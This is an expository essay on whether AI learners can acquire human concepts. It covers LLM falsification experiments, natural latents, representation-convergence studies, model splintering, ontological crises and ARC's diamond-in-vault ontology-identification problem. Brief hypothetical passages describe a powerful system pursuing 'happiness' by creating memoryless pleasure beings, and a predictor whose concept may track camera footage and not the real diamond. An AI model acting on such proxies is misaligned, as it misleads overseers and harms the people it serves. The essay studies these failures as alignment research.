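A learner that has the right candidate must still recognise it. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) examines 186 geometry problems that a model got wrong when it gave its single most likely answer. For 79 per cent of them, the correct answer appeared among sixteen samples. On the harder of the paper's two test sets, the selection method closed only about an eighth of the gap between taking a majority vote and always choosing the correct answer when it was among the samples. The samples were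 final answers, with no labelled examples to test them on. A learner of rules can discard every candidate that contradicts a label, but it also has to choose when several remain.

### Looking for evidence against a rule

A learner that follows information gain never tests an input on which all its rules agree, so it might do better if it deliberately tried to refute its rules. Peter Wason's 1960 experiment tested whether people try to refute their own guesses. He told 29 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule, and they proposed other triples to discover it. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tries 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24. Both fit the hidden rule, and the person grows more confident. But the rule was "any three numbers in increasing order", and they could have discovered this by trying a triple their guess rejects, such as 1, 2, 3. Only six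 participants got the rule right on their first attempt.

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested eleven language-model set-ups on a version of this task with many different rules. On each of up to 45 turns, the model states its guess, proposes a triple and gets a yes or no. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that answered without reasoning first found the rule in 6 per cent of games, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found it in 73 per cent. All the models proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than triples that contradicted it. For a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with reasoning, the ratio was about seven to one. Models that proposed contradicting triples more often tended to succeed more often. Longer reasoning also raised success rates, but it did not make the models propose contradicting triples more often.

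Two prompts that psychologists had developed for people raised the average success rate from 42 to 56 per cent in the six set-ups that reasoned before answering. One tells the model to build a new triple that is the opposite of its last one in some respect. The other asks for two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Several of the models that answered without reasoning did worse with the two-rule prompt. Jhaveri and colleagues then trained models on the behaviour that the prompts had produced, and the trained models were also better at a different rule-finding game and at correcting their own mistakes in mathematics.

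Testing a guess on cases that fit it can show that the guess is wrong. If the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the hidden rule is "even numbers going up by two", then 1, 2, 3 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes it. Jhaveri and colleagues note this, but they chose mostly broad hidden rules, for which testing cases that don't fit the guess matters more. A learner that doesn't know whether its rule is too broad or too narrow needs both kinds of test. In the number game, the learner that had settled on "powers of two" would have discovered its mistake by asking about 24, which its rule rejects, or about 2, which its rule accepts.

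### Concepts that resist wording

Ellis restricts his method to abstract concepts such as "prime numbers less than 30" and excludes those that depend on perception or movement, such as "dog" and "chewing". People recognise dogs easily, but almost no one could write a definition of "dog" that a program could apply to a photograph. People can also recognise a friend's voice, or the kind of music they like to work to, without being able to state the rule.

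A sentence can still name such a concept. Ellis suggests that a neural network could replace the program and judge whether an example fits the words, and the shopping system does something like this when it asks a language model whether a product suits a customer's answer. The network then largely determines which examples fit, so realizability depends on what it has learned. In the tank story, a language model would surely propose the phrase "Soviet tank". But if the network that judges the pictures has learned to label bright ones Soviet, the learner will have the wrong concept even though its words are right, and asking for more sentences won't help.

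Even when a program can apply the words, the person and the model may interpret them differently. One human description of an ARC puzzle mentions a "color pattern on the left side" of the grid. GPT-4 failed to identify which part of the grid this meant and treated the first three columns as the pattern. It wrote a correct program from its own description, which mentioned a "3x3 colored square". People also rely on shared experience. In a puzzle with falling blocks, the people in Qiu and colleagues' study wrote rules about dropping an object and deleting any full row, much as in Tetris. GPT-4 wrote a rule about which numbers to replace in which cells, and got the pattern wrong.

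Differences of this kind can be small enough that the examples don't reveal them. Suppose a person describes their concept as "between 4 and 14" and means to include both ends. In Python, the most natural way to write that range stops at 13. If the person has labelled only 3 and 4, the mistaken program fits both labels. If the learner wrote several programs for each sentence and compared them, it could notice that some accept 14 and others don't, and ask the person about 14. Wang and colleagues' procedure writes several programs but returns the first that passes every example, so it would ignore that disagreement.

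People can read hypotheses written in words, which is an advantage over every hypothesis class described so far. Someone who sees the list "powers of two, square numbers, numbers ending in 6, even numbers" can reply that they meant multiples of 8, and the learner can add that rule without an engineer. This requires the person to look at the list and be able to say what they mean, so it doesn't work for concepts they can only recognise. It also doesn't work when a rule on the list has the right wording but the model applies it differently, because the person agrees with the wording and has no reason to look further.

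## Evidence that learned concepts match human ones

A person who writes "Soviet tank" may mean a different concept from the one a network uses to judge whether pictures match those words. Some researchers expect the two concepts to match, because capable learners that study the same world should come to divide it up in much the same way. If they are right, nobody would need to design a hypothesis class that contains the intended concept. The class could consist of the concepts the learner had already formed, which would include the intended one.

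Such a class could also be small enough to search with a few labels. A yes/no label carries at most one bit, so 14 well-chosen labels can be enough to find the concept a person meant among 10,000. People seem to learn words in a similar way. Babies pick up a new word from a handful of examples, and three yes/no labels can't separate more than eight candidates. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that a baby must therefore do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before hearing the word.

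### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, stated this hope as the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He proposes that the physical world "abstracts well", meaning that the information about a system that matters far away from it is much simpler than the system itself. A gas, for example, contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room needs to know little more than its temperature and pressure. He also proposes that these simple summaries are the concepts people typically use, and that a wide variety of minds will learn to use approximately the same ones. Wentworth writes that the hypothesis, if true, would dramatically simplify AI alignment.

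In a comment on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader separates the claim that some abstractions are useful from the claim that they are unique. The reader thinks competing schools of science suggest that a phenomenon can have several useful descriptions, but is still optimistic because a system could "cast a net wide enough" to include the human concepts along with the others. For a learner that asks questions, uniqueness mostly affects how much work is needed to find the intended concept. If useful concepts are unique, the learner's own concept is the intended one. If they are not, the learner has to keep every rival in its version space and use labels to choose between them, and someone has to ensure that the candidate hypotheses include the intended concept.

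### When one mind's concept must appear in another's

Wentworth and Lorell try to prove that some concepts have to be shared. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who each build a probabilistic model of the same observations. The models contain latents, which are quantities that neither agent observes directly, such as the temperature of a gas or the bias of a die. Alice and Bob may use different latents, so Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that hers is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

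The answer uses two conditions on a latent Λ and a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂. Under mediation, the observations are independent once Λ is known:

P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) · P(x₂ | λ).

Under redundancy, either observation alone is enough to work out Λ. In terms of entropy,

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0.

A latent that meets both conditions is called a natural latent. Suppose X₁ is a photograph of the front half of a bicycle and X₂ a photograph of the back half. The frame has one colour, and each half has its own scratches. The colour is a natural latent, because either photograph reveals it, and once someone knows it, they can learn nothing more about the back from the scratches at the front.

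Suppose Alice's latent is the bicycle's colour and Bob's is any latent that satisfies mediation, meaning that the front and back photographs are independent given it. If Bob's latent did not determine whether the bicycle was red or blue, then given that latent the front photograph would sometimes be red and the back one sometimes blue. Because the photographs are independent given the latent, a red front would sometimes come with a blue back. That never happens, so Bob's latent must determine the colour.

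Only natural latents are guaranteed to be found in Bob's model. Bob could use the whole front photograph or the whole back one as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. Anything Alice can be sure of finding in his model must therefore be readable from each photograph alone, which is the redundancy condition. If her latent were "the colour and the scratches at the front" and Bob used the back photograph, she would not find her latent in his model.

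The result also holds when the conditions are only approximately met. If mediation fails by at most ε_med bits and redundancy by at most ε_red bits, then at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty remain about Alice's latent given Bob's. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of flipping a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, noting which side came up more often, and then doing the same again. The two batches nearly always give the same majority, so redundancy fails by only about 0.058 bits. The flips are exactly independent given the bias, so the mediation error is zero. The bias therefore leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

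If Alice is a person and Bob is a learner, the theorem offers a way to get realizability without starting from a list of hypotheses. When the person's concept is a natural latent over things that both make the same predictions about, the learner's latents contain enough information to compute it. This holds even if the learner has many latents that the person lacks.

### What the theorem assumes

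Wentworth and Lorell assume, rather than derive, that Alice and Bob assign exactly the same probabilities to the observations. A learner that can register only brightness would predict a second photograph of the same tank differently from a person, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. A large model trained to predict a lot of text and images is a better candidate, but its predictions have to match the person's for the particular observations that the concept connects. For a concept such as harm, those may be rare events that neither the model nor the person predicts well.

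Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, and the choice matters. Suppose the temperature in a town each morning and each afternoon is a seasonal value plus some independent, equally large, bell-shaped variation. If the variation is small, the seasonal value can be estimated closely from either reading, so it is an approximate natural latent. The same data could be recorded as a daily average and a difference between afternoon and morning. These two numbers are independent, so they share no information for a latent to capture. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture X₁ and X₂ as separated in space or time. It seems reasonable to expect most learners to divide the world that way, since distant things affect each other less than near ones. It is much harder to say what the separate parts would be for consent or fairness.

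Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. Suppose two friends each like half the films they see and agree on three films in four. Every combination of verdicts occurs, so no quantity that varies from film to film can be worked out with certainty from each friend's verdict alone. A quantity that never varies can't explain their agreement. One model might explain it by the quality of the films and another by the friends' similar upbringing, and the theorem does not guarantee that either model contains the other's latent. With 1,000 viewers, the share of people who like a film is an approximate natural latent, because two groups of 500 would give nearly the same estimate of it. But a person who asks for "a good film" may not mean one that most people like.

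The theorem is also about information, and doesn't guarantee that a learner can compute the concept. Bob's latents might determine Alice's concept only through a calculation that no practical learner could carry out, just as an encrypted diary contains the same information as the original but is useless to someone without the key. Realizability requires the function from Bob's latents to Alice's concept to be in the hypothesis class.

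Wentworth and Lorell call the conditions a first step. They base the general case for convergence on experience. People can talk to one another, researchers find structure in neural networks that people can interpret, and separately trained networks can be merged and seem to form similar internal representations. Researchers have since tested the last of these observations more closely than the others.

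### Scoring how alike two networks are

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called its representation of that input. Two networks use different coordinates, and often lists of different lengths, so researchers compare the relations between inputs, such as which pictures each network places close together.

One common score counts shared neighbours. For each input i, a researcher finds the k inputs nearest to it in network X and the k nearest in network Y, and takes the fraction that appear in both sets. The score is the average over all n inputs:

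S = (1/n) · Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k.

If a photograph of a bridge has the same ten nearest pictures in both networks, it contributes 1 to the score, and if only two of the ten match, it contributes 0.2. Other scores, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), use the size of the similarity between every pair of inputs. To compare a vision network with a language model, researchers give pictures to the first and their captions to the second, and treat each picture and its caption as the same item.

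Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used the neighbour score to argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when trained on different kinds of data. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to one another than the weak ones did. Language models that predicted text better also matched vision models more closely in which Wikipedia pictures and captions they grouped together. Vision models trained on pairs of pictures and captions matched language models most closely, and further training on a standard image-classification task reduced the match.

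One proposed explanation for why networks learn similar representations is a form of the realizability argument. A small network may be unable to express the best representation for its training objective, and two small networks will then learn different substitutes. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best one, so they converge on it. Learning more tasks adds constraints, and training's bias toward simple solutions narrows the options further. But the representation they converge on is best only for the training objective, so it could lack a person's concept if the objective never rewarded the distinction the person cares about.

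Huh and colleagues also give a mathematical case. They consider learners that judge whether two observations occurred close together in time. At the optimum, the similarity that such a learner gives to a and b equals, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

K(a, b) = ln [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If tanks appear in 1 per cent of scenes, mud in 10 per cent and both in 0.5 per cent, tanks and mud occur together five times as often as they would by chance, and K is about 1.6. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same for pictures and for sentences, so a vision learner and a language learner arrive at the same similarities.

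Real pictures and sentences don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues cite a reviewer's example, "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and hard to photograph. They found that longer, more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models, which fits their idea that agreement depends on how much information the two kinds of data share. They expect no convergence for systems built for one narrow task. They add that researchers often try to make AI systems resemble people, so some of the convergence may come from this aim.

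The best agreement between language and vision models was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, so on average two networks shared about 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Among 1,024 items, two unrelated networks would share about 0.1 neighbours per item. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 shows strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with large differences still to explain.

### Corrections to the scores

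Agreement can look higher in large networks even when they have nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two reasons. Scores such as CKA depend on how strongly each number in one representation varies with each number in the other. For unrelated representations with d_x and d_y independent, standardised numbers per item, the expected sum of squared covariances over n items is

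d_x · d_y / (n − 1),

which grows with the size of the networks. In the comparison of vision and language models, some representations had eight times as many numbers as there were items. Researchers also compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each offer 900 chances to find a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by shuffling the items in one network, so that each picture goes with the wrong caption, and repeating the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best pair of layers. This gives a threshold τ that only one shuffled score in twenty would exceed. The corrected score is

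max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0],

where s is the original score. For example, an original score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.45 becomes 0.09, while 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the test on 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correction reduced linear CKA's correlation with the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and corrected CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. For the neighbour score, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are converging on which items are close to one another, but not on the distances between them, and call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks with the same overall geometry would also have the same neighbours. They caution that no ground truth exists for how similar two representations are, so the scores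 are evidence of convergence but do not prove it.

The finding could mean that networks match in small neighbourhoods but differ in the larger arrangement, or that they match in the relations between items but differ in the distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tests these explanations using each network's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n items with the smallest total length. The share of links that two networks' trees have in common measures how well their overall arrangements match, without requiring the lengths to match. After the same correction, this score also rose with model size and was significantly above chance for all 204 pairs. Across pairs, its rank correlation with the neighbour score was 0.968.

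You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that fell as its lengths in the two networks diverged:

w = exp(−|ln D_X − ln D_Y| / τ),

where D_X and D_Y are the rescaled lengths and τ (unrelated to the threshold above) sets how much mismatch to tolerate.

| Tolerance τ | Weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10 per cent | Neighbour score left | Tree score left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 100% | 100% |
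| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Part of this fall is unavoidable because, as You and colleagues acknowledge, a stricter test always lowers the score. The figures in the second row even suggest that most shared links have fairly similar lengths. The stronger evidence is that the scores rise less with model size as the test becomes stricter. Larger networks agree more about which things belong together, but there is less sign that they agree more about how far apart things are. You and colleagues found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and language models.

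Neighbour agreement also depends on how many items a researcher compares. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), agreement between vision and language models on the single nearest neighbour fell about fiftyfold as the collection grew, while agreement between two vision models or two language models fell at most twofold over the same range. Some fall is expected because chance agreement shrinks too. But in a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a spaniel picture may be the only other dog, so two networks will agree if both can recognise dogs, whereas in a large collection they have to pick the same dog. *Back into Plato's Cave* therefore interprets the original scores as evidence that the networks share broad categories, and as much weaker evidence that they share fine distinctions.

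Researchers also disagree about what the remaining agreement means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) says the link between performance and similarity is "limited to the KNN overlap metric" (the neighbour score), though You and colleagues have since found a similar trend with their trees. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models' representations share structure but rejects the Platonic explanation, partly because the distribution of events in the world is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge to it.

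### Comparisons with people

These scores all compare one network with another, but Huh and colleagues also cite some human evidence. Language models trained only on text represent colours at distances from one another that closely match how people perceive them, and the match improves as the models grow. Vision models trained on apparently unrelated tasks also match people's judgements of which images look alike.

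The largest comparisons with people use an odd-one-out task. A participant sees three objects, such as a hammer, a saw and an apple, and picks the one that belongs least with the others. For a network, researchers can compute the similarity of each pair and treat the object outside the most similar pair as its choice. In 2025 Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million such judgements on 1,854 natural objects from language models and multimodal models, which process images as well as text. They summarised the judgements with 66 dimensions that were mostly easy to interpret, and the objects clustered much as they do in people's judgements. They conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with human ones but are not identical to them.

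Also in 2025, Mahner and colleagues applied the same kind of analysis to a network trained on natural images, with a less encouraging result. People mostly group objects by meaning, such as whether something is food or a tool, while the network relied much more on visual properties, such as shape and texture. Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to interpret from their highest-scoring images, but the researchers found substantial differences when they compared them directly with the human dimensions. A person who labels a dimension from its top images can therefore be wrong about how the network uses it for other images.

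Muttenthaler and colleagues observed in 2025 that human concepts form a hierarchy, from fine distinctions such as one dog breed against another to broad ones such as living against non-living things, and that vision models miss some of these levels. They trained one model to imitate human similarity judgements and used it to adjust other models that were already trained. The adjusted models matched people's judgements and uncertainty better. They also performed better on several other tasks and on images unlike those in their training data. This suggests that the networks could represent the human concepts, but that ordinary training had given those concepts too little weight.

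### A shared arrangement and a shared boundary

If a simple rule can read a concept off a network's representation, the concept is realizable for a learner that uses such rules, on the inputs where the rule works. Researchers usually check this by fitting a linear rule, called a probe, to labelled examples. But a linear rule over d numbers can fit any yes/no labels on up to d + 1 examples in general position, so a probe on a representation of 4,096 numbers can fit 1,000 such examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Only the probe's accuracy on new examples is evidence that the representation encodes the concept, and those examples have to include cases where the intended concept and the alternative concepts give different labels.

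A high similarity score is much weaker evidence of a matching concept than a working probe. The threshold and interval learners arrange the numbers from 1 to 16 in the same way, but one accepts 15 and the other can reject it. Likewise, a person and a network could represent the same situations as similar but draw the boundary of "harm" in different places.

Average agreement can also hide serious errors about a few concepts. The 1,854 objects in the odd-one-out experiments form about 1.06 billion possible sets of three, and each object appears in only 0.16 per cent of them. A model that got every judgement about ten of the objects wrong and matched people on the rest would still agree with them more than 98 per cent of the time. The objects are also things people can photograph, such as animals, tools and food, so the average provides almost no evidence about whether a model's concepts of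 consent, deception or harm match people's, and errors about those concepts would matter most.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the problem to the disjunction problem, an old one in the philosophy of mind. Suppose a state in an animal's brain becomes active when the animal sees a horse or a cow on a dark night. The state might represent "horse" and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "horse, or cow in the dark" and always be right. Statistics about when the state is active fit both descriptions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* argues that similarity scores can't resolve this, and that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis may need to examine how a system uses a representation in its tasks. The same ambiguity arises between "Soviet tank" and "bright picture" when both fit every label.

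Methods that extract concepts from inside a network face this problem too. Dictionary learning, a common approach, rewrites each representation h as a sum of a few directions taken from a long list:

h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m, with most of the a's equal to zero.

To name a learned direction, a person or another language model looks at the inputs for which it is strongly active, as researchers do in concept ablation. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that most recent methods for comparing representations and extracting concepts implicitly assume that one shared latent space generates all the observations, and that training recovers it. Dictionary learning also assumes that each observation involves only a few concepts. These methods therefore start from a kind of realizability assumption, so finding interpretable directions with them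 is weak evidence for it. People also notice the directions they can name, and an intended concept without its own direction is missing from the list of named directions.

The list is still useful. Picking one concept from 10,000 takes about 13 bits, compared with about 37 bits for picking a combination of three. If the person's concept is on the list or close to one that is, the learner needs few labels. Otherwise, the learner can fail in the usual way, by becoming sure of the nearest concept on the list.

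### When the models agree only with one another

Convergence also affects systems that ask a person only when several networks disagree. It reduces the number of questions, but if the networks are converging on a concept other than the person's, they are more likely to all be wrong together, in which case the person isn't asked.

The neighbour and tree scores can't show which concept the networks share, so two networks that both sort tank pictures by brightness might score very well. The odd-one-out results add to the concern raised by the correlated errors of accurate language models, because networks with the same training objective could all rely too much on visual properties. The best protection is still to have people label a random sample of the inputs on which all the networks agree.

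### Useful concepts that people lack

Capable systems may also find concepts that no person has. Schut and colleagues looked for some in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from its internal representations, kept those that seemed new compared with human games, and taught them to four grandmasters by showing positions that illustrated each one. All four got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in such positions. So people can sometimes learn a machine's concept from examples, though these four were among the best players in the world, and AlphaZero could supply the right move for every position.

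Extra concepts don't remove the intended one. In the theorem about Alice and Bob, Alice can find her natural latent in Bob's model however much else it contains. But each extra concept that fits the labels is another hypothesis to eliminate, and some are hard for a person to judge. Suppose a doctor labels lung scans "healthy" or "ill", and the learner has found a faint pattern, invisible to doctors, that appears a year before other signs of disease. "Ill by the visible signs" and "has the faint pattern or the visible signs" give the same label to every scan the doctor has labelled so far. When they give different labels to a new scan, the learner asks the doctor, who sees nothing wrong and answers "healthy", so the learner drops the second hypothesis.

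If the doctor meant "what I would call ill", the learner was right to eliminate the hypothesis. If she meant "has the disease", her label was wrong, and the learner eliminated the hypothesis that was closer to what she meant. The intended concept was in the class, but her answers could not lead the learner to it. A follow-up scan a year later could have done so if the learner had kept the hypothesis and been able to wait for the result.

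## Concepts that do not settle new cases

The doctor who labelled lung scans meant something definite by "ill", even though the learner couldn't work it out from her answers. Sometimes, though, the person's concept doesn't settle a new case, such as when a learner that has learned "4 to 14" on whole numbers is asked whether 14.5 belongs.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this feature of concepts "open texture" in 1945. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, say that a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the way people have used the word nor any other fact settles whether the word applies. Their everyday example, from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, is "mother". Adoption aside, people could once assume that the same woman produced the egg, carried the pregnancy and raised the child. Egg donation and surrogacy can now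 make these three different women, and the older use of the word does not determine which of them is the mother.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, and people can fix that by agreeing to call a man tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres. "Mother" was not vague, since people applied it confidently in the cases they met. But no definition could have covered every new case, because nobody knew which cases would arise. A learner trained on a million families from before egg donation would find that "produced the egg" and "carried the pregnancy" both fit every label. The people who gave the labels couldn't have said which they meant, because they had never needed to choose.

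Some philosophers make an exception for words like "gold". On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the familiar samples, so gold's atomic number settled cases that nobody had yet considered. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, many words may work like this. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics but point out that how people classify things depends on their purposes. For example, a cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a botanist groups them with oranges.

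The philosopher Hanoch Ben-Yami objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. The distinction matters for a learner because a person may hesitate over a case when she can't tell what the answer is or when there isn't one yet, and the hesitation looks the same either way.

### Model splintering

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, gave a general account of such breakdowns in 2020 and called them model splintering. He represents a model as three things,

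M = {F, E, Q},

where F is a set of features, E is the set of environments in which the model works, and Q is a probability distribution that predicts some features from others. For a simple model of gases, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, E is the range of ordinary conditions, and Q is the ideal gas law. A more accurate model adds a feature for the size of the molecules, which differs between gases. One litre of gas in the old model then corresponds to one litre of nitrogen, one litre of oxygen and so on in the new one.

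Let q be the map that takes each new environment to the old one by ignoring the extra features. If R is a reward or category defined on the old features, then a version R* on the new features is a legitimate extension when

R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new environment e that corresponds to an old one. The equation places no condition on environments that the old model didn't cover, and there the extensions can disagree.

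Armstrong works through an example that he takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory sorts two kinds of object. Rubes are red, smooth cubes that don't glow in the dark, and bleggs are blue, furry eggs that do. Suppose the old reward counts red objects and the new model has all four features. On ordinary rubes and bleggs, counting red objects gives the same total as counting cubes, and so does any weighted sum of the four rube features whose weights add up to 1. Even a sum that gives redness a weight of −1 works, if cubes get 1 and smoothness and darkness get 0.5 each. These rules come apart on new objects:

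| Object | Count red | Count cubes | Four equal weights | Negative weight on red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rube | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ordinary blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furry cube that doesn't glow | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Red, furry egg that glows | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| Blue, smooth cube that doesn't glow | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 2 |

A category can still carry over in only one way when a new feature or shade appears. If some rubes turn out to be reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, but the other three features still go together, all the reasonable extensions agree. If the features no longer occur together, the category carries over in several ways. If the new model has nothing that corresponds to the old features, the category may not carry over at all.

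Armstrong has to restrict the extensions to "natural" ones, because "count red objects, except for this particular one" always satisfies the equation too. The universal class had the same difficulty with single-input exceptions. Armstrong prefers simple extensions and ignores small disagreements, but he leaves open how to measure simplicity and how much disagreement to tolerate. The simplest extension can also be wrong. A commenter on his proposal imagined a factory that keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. The sorting robot should leave those two alone, even though an exception for them looks as arbitrary as any other.

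A learner can also settle an ambiguity without noticing. Suppose colour is the only feature it knows when it leaves the training environment. The rule "count red objects" then carries over in only one way. If the learner later learns about shape, the rule again carries over in only one way, because by then the learner has seen it apply to objects of every shape. But every red object in the training environment was a cube, so the labels never distinguished counting red objects from counting cubes. Armstrong therefore recommends comparing each new model directly with the training environment rather than with the previous model in the chain.

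Another commenter separated two causes that Armstrong treats together. If a classifier trained on black cats and white dogs is shown a white cat, its features are the same as before and only the world has changed. In other cases the learner changes by acquiring new features. The consequences may be similar, but a designer would prevent the first problem by monitoring the inputs and the second by controlling how the system revises its model.

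### When the category is happiness

Armstrong applies the same analysis to human values. Suppose a programmer tells a powerful system to increase human happiness. Happy people today tend to have friends, good health, interesting thoughts, some freedom of action, a personality and a continuous sense of who they are. The word "happiness" works well because these features mostly occur together, but a system able to reshape the world could separate them. It might create beings that feel constant pleasure but have no memory from one moment to the next.

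Armstrong thinks there is currently no answer to whether such beings are happy. People will choose how to extend the word. He also thinks some extensions are clearly wrong, since statues of happy people shouldn't count, and some features, such as being made of carbon, clearly don't matter. The concept therefore behaves like a partial hypothesis, settled on some inputs and open on others. The concept of honour has broken down further, from what once seemed a single thing into reputation, personal integrity, chastity, noble rank and several other ideas.

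### Carrying a goal into a new model

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers what happens to a system's goal when the system replaces its model of the world, which he calls its ontology. His example is a system that learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything. Defining goals entirely by what the system senses would avoid this problem, because its senses stay the same. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about the room, and a sensor reading is only a proxy for it.

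His method builds a translation, φ, which takes each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. If U is the old goal, written as a score for each old state, the new goal is U applied after φ. To find φ, he also uses a second translation, φ⁻¹, from the old model to the new, and looks for a pair that lets each model simulate the other. For every action x, this requires

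T₁ˣ ≈ φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ and A₁ ≈ A₀ φ,

where T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ are the old and new models' tables for how x changes the state, and A₀ and A₁ are their tables for what the system would sense in each state. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should give nearly the same prediction as the new model. The same has to hold in the other direction, and de Blanc measures the mismatch by KL divergence.

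He tested this on a system that thinks it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can sense only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A simple search from random starting points found several solutions, and the best of ten runs translated the new positions as follows:

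| New position | Translation into the old corridor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Position 1 |
| 2 | Position 2 |
| 3 | Position 2 or 3, about equally likely |
| 4 | Position 3 |
| 5 | Position 4 |

The system's goal becomes standing at position 5, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the old position 3, the same translation would give the new position 4 a score of 1 and the new position 3 a score of about 0.5. The person had no view about a five-position corridor, so that second score comes from the method and is not an even chance that they wanted position 3.

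De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, requires the sensors and actions to stay the same, and is too slow for large models. It also preserves whatever helps with prediction, which may not be what the person cares about. If two states produce the same sensor readings and respond the same way to the system's actions, the method treats them as the same, even if one of them matters a great deal to someone.

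### Questions to an unfamiliar model

Large learned models raise a similar problem in reverse, where the person keeps the old concepts but nobody designed the new model. Ontology identification is the task of finding what corresponds to a person's concept inside such a model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety organisation, illustrates it with a vault that contains a diamond. A system predicts future camera footage from present footage and a plan for operating the vault's machinery. A person wants to ask the system whether the diamond will still be there, but can supply correct answers only for simple plans. Those answers may all fit both "the diamond is in the vault" and "the cameras show a diamond in the vault".

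Some researchers who responded to ARC argued that no automatic method can do this safely from a limited set of easy cases. They suppose that a method exists that never answers yes when the truth is no, and that correctly answers yes in at least one case outside the easy set. They then add that case to the easy set and run the method again. If the runs never stall, the method eventually answers every case, however strange, from the original easy ones.

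They find this unbelievable because extending a concept depends on what people value. In their example, a surgical plan would turn a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. Every organ would work, but the dog would starve because it couldn't digest any food on Earth. The same operation on a diamond would do no harm. A method that extends both "the dog is healthy" and "the diamond is in the vault" needs information about what people want from dogs and from diamonds, which answers to simple factual questions don't provide.

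The researchers say they have no formal proof, and commenters found weak points. Running the method repeatedly can't extract more information than the labels contain. The researchers agree, but reply that nobody knows how much that is. Also, no real method can guarantee that it never gives a false yes. If each run has an independent 99 per cent chance of adding no errors, a hundred runs have about a 37 per cent chance of adding none.

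A more constructive objection is that the method could answer "ambiguous" in strange cases. A planner would then choose plans that keep the diamond clearly safe, and would never need to know whether a diamond ground to dust still counts. The researchers reply that knowing when to stop extending a concept already requires knowing what people value, since turning a dog around is harmless but turning it into its mirror image is not. This seems right for a learner meant to extend concepts as far as is safe. A learner that stops earlier needs to know less about people's values, but it will reject many harmless cases.

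The impossibility claim is too general. Finite data can't fix a translation if every rule is a candidate, but they can with a narrower class. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) proves a result of this kind for situations that people describe by a list of attributes, each present or absent. In one version, the probability of a concept value c, given the set S of attributes present, is

p(c | S) = exp(Σ h_T(c)) / Z(S),

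where the sum runs over the permitted groups T of attributes that all lie within S, and Z(S) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the permitted groups contain at most two attributes. With 20 attributes there are 1,048,576 combinations, but only 211 of them have two attributes or fewer. Under some further conditions, any two models in the class whose features are equivalent on those 211 combinations also have equivalent features on all the rest.

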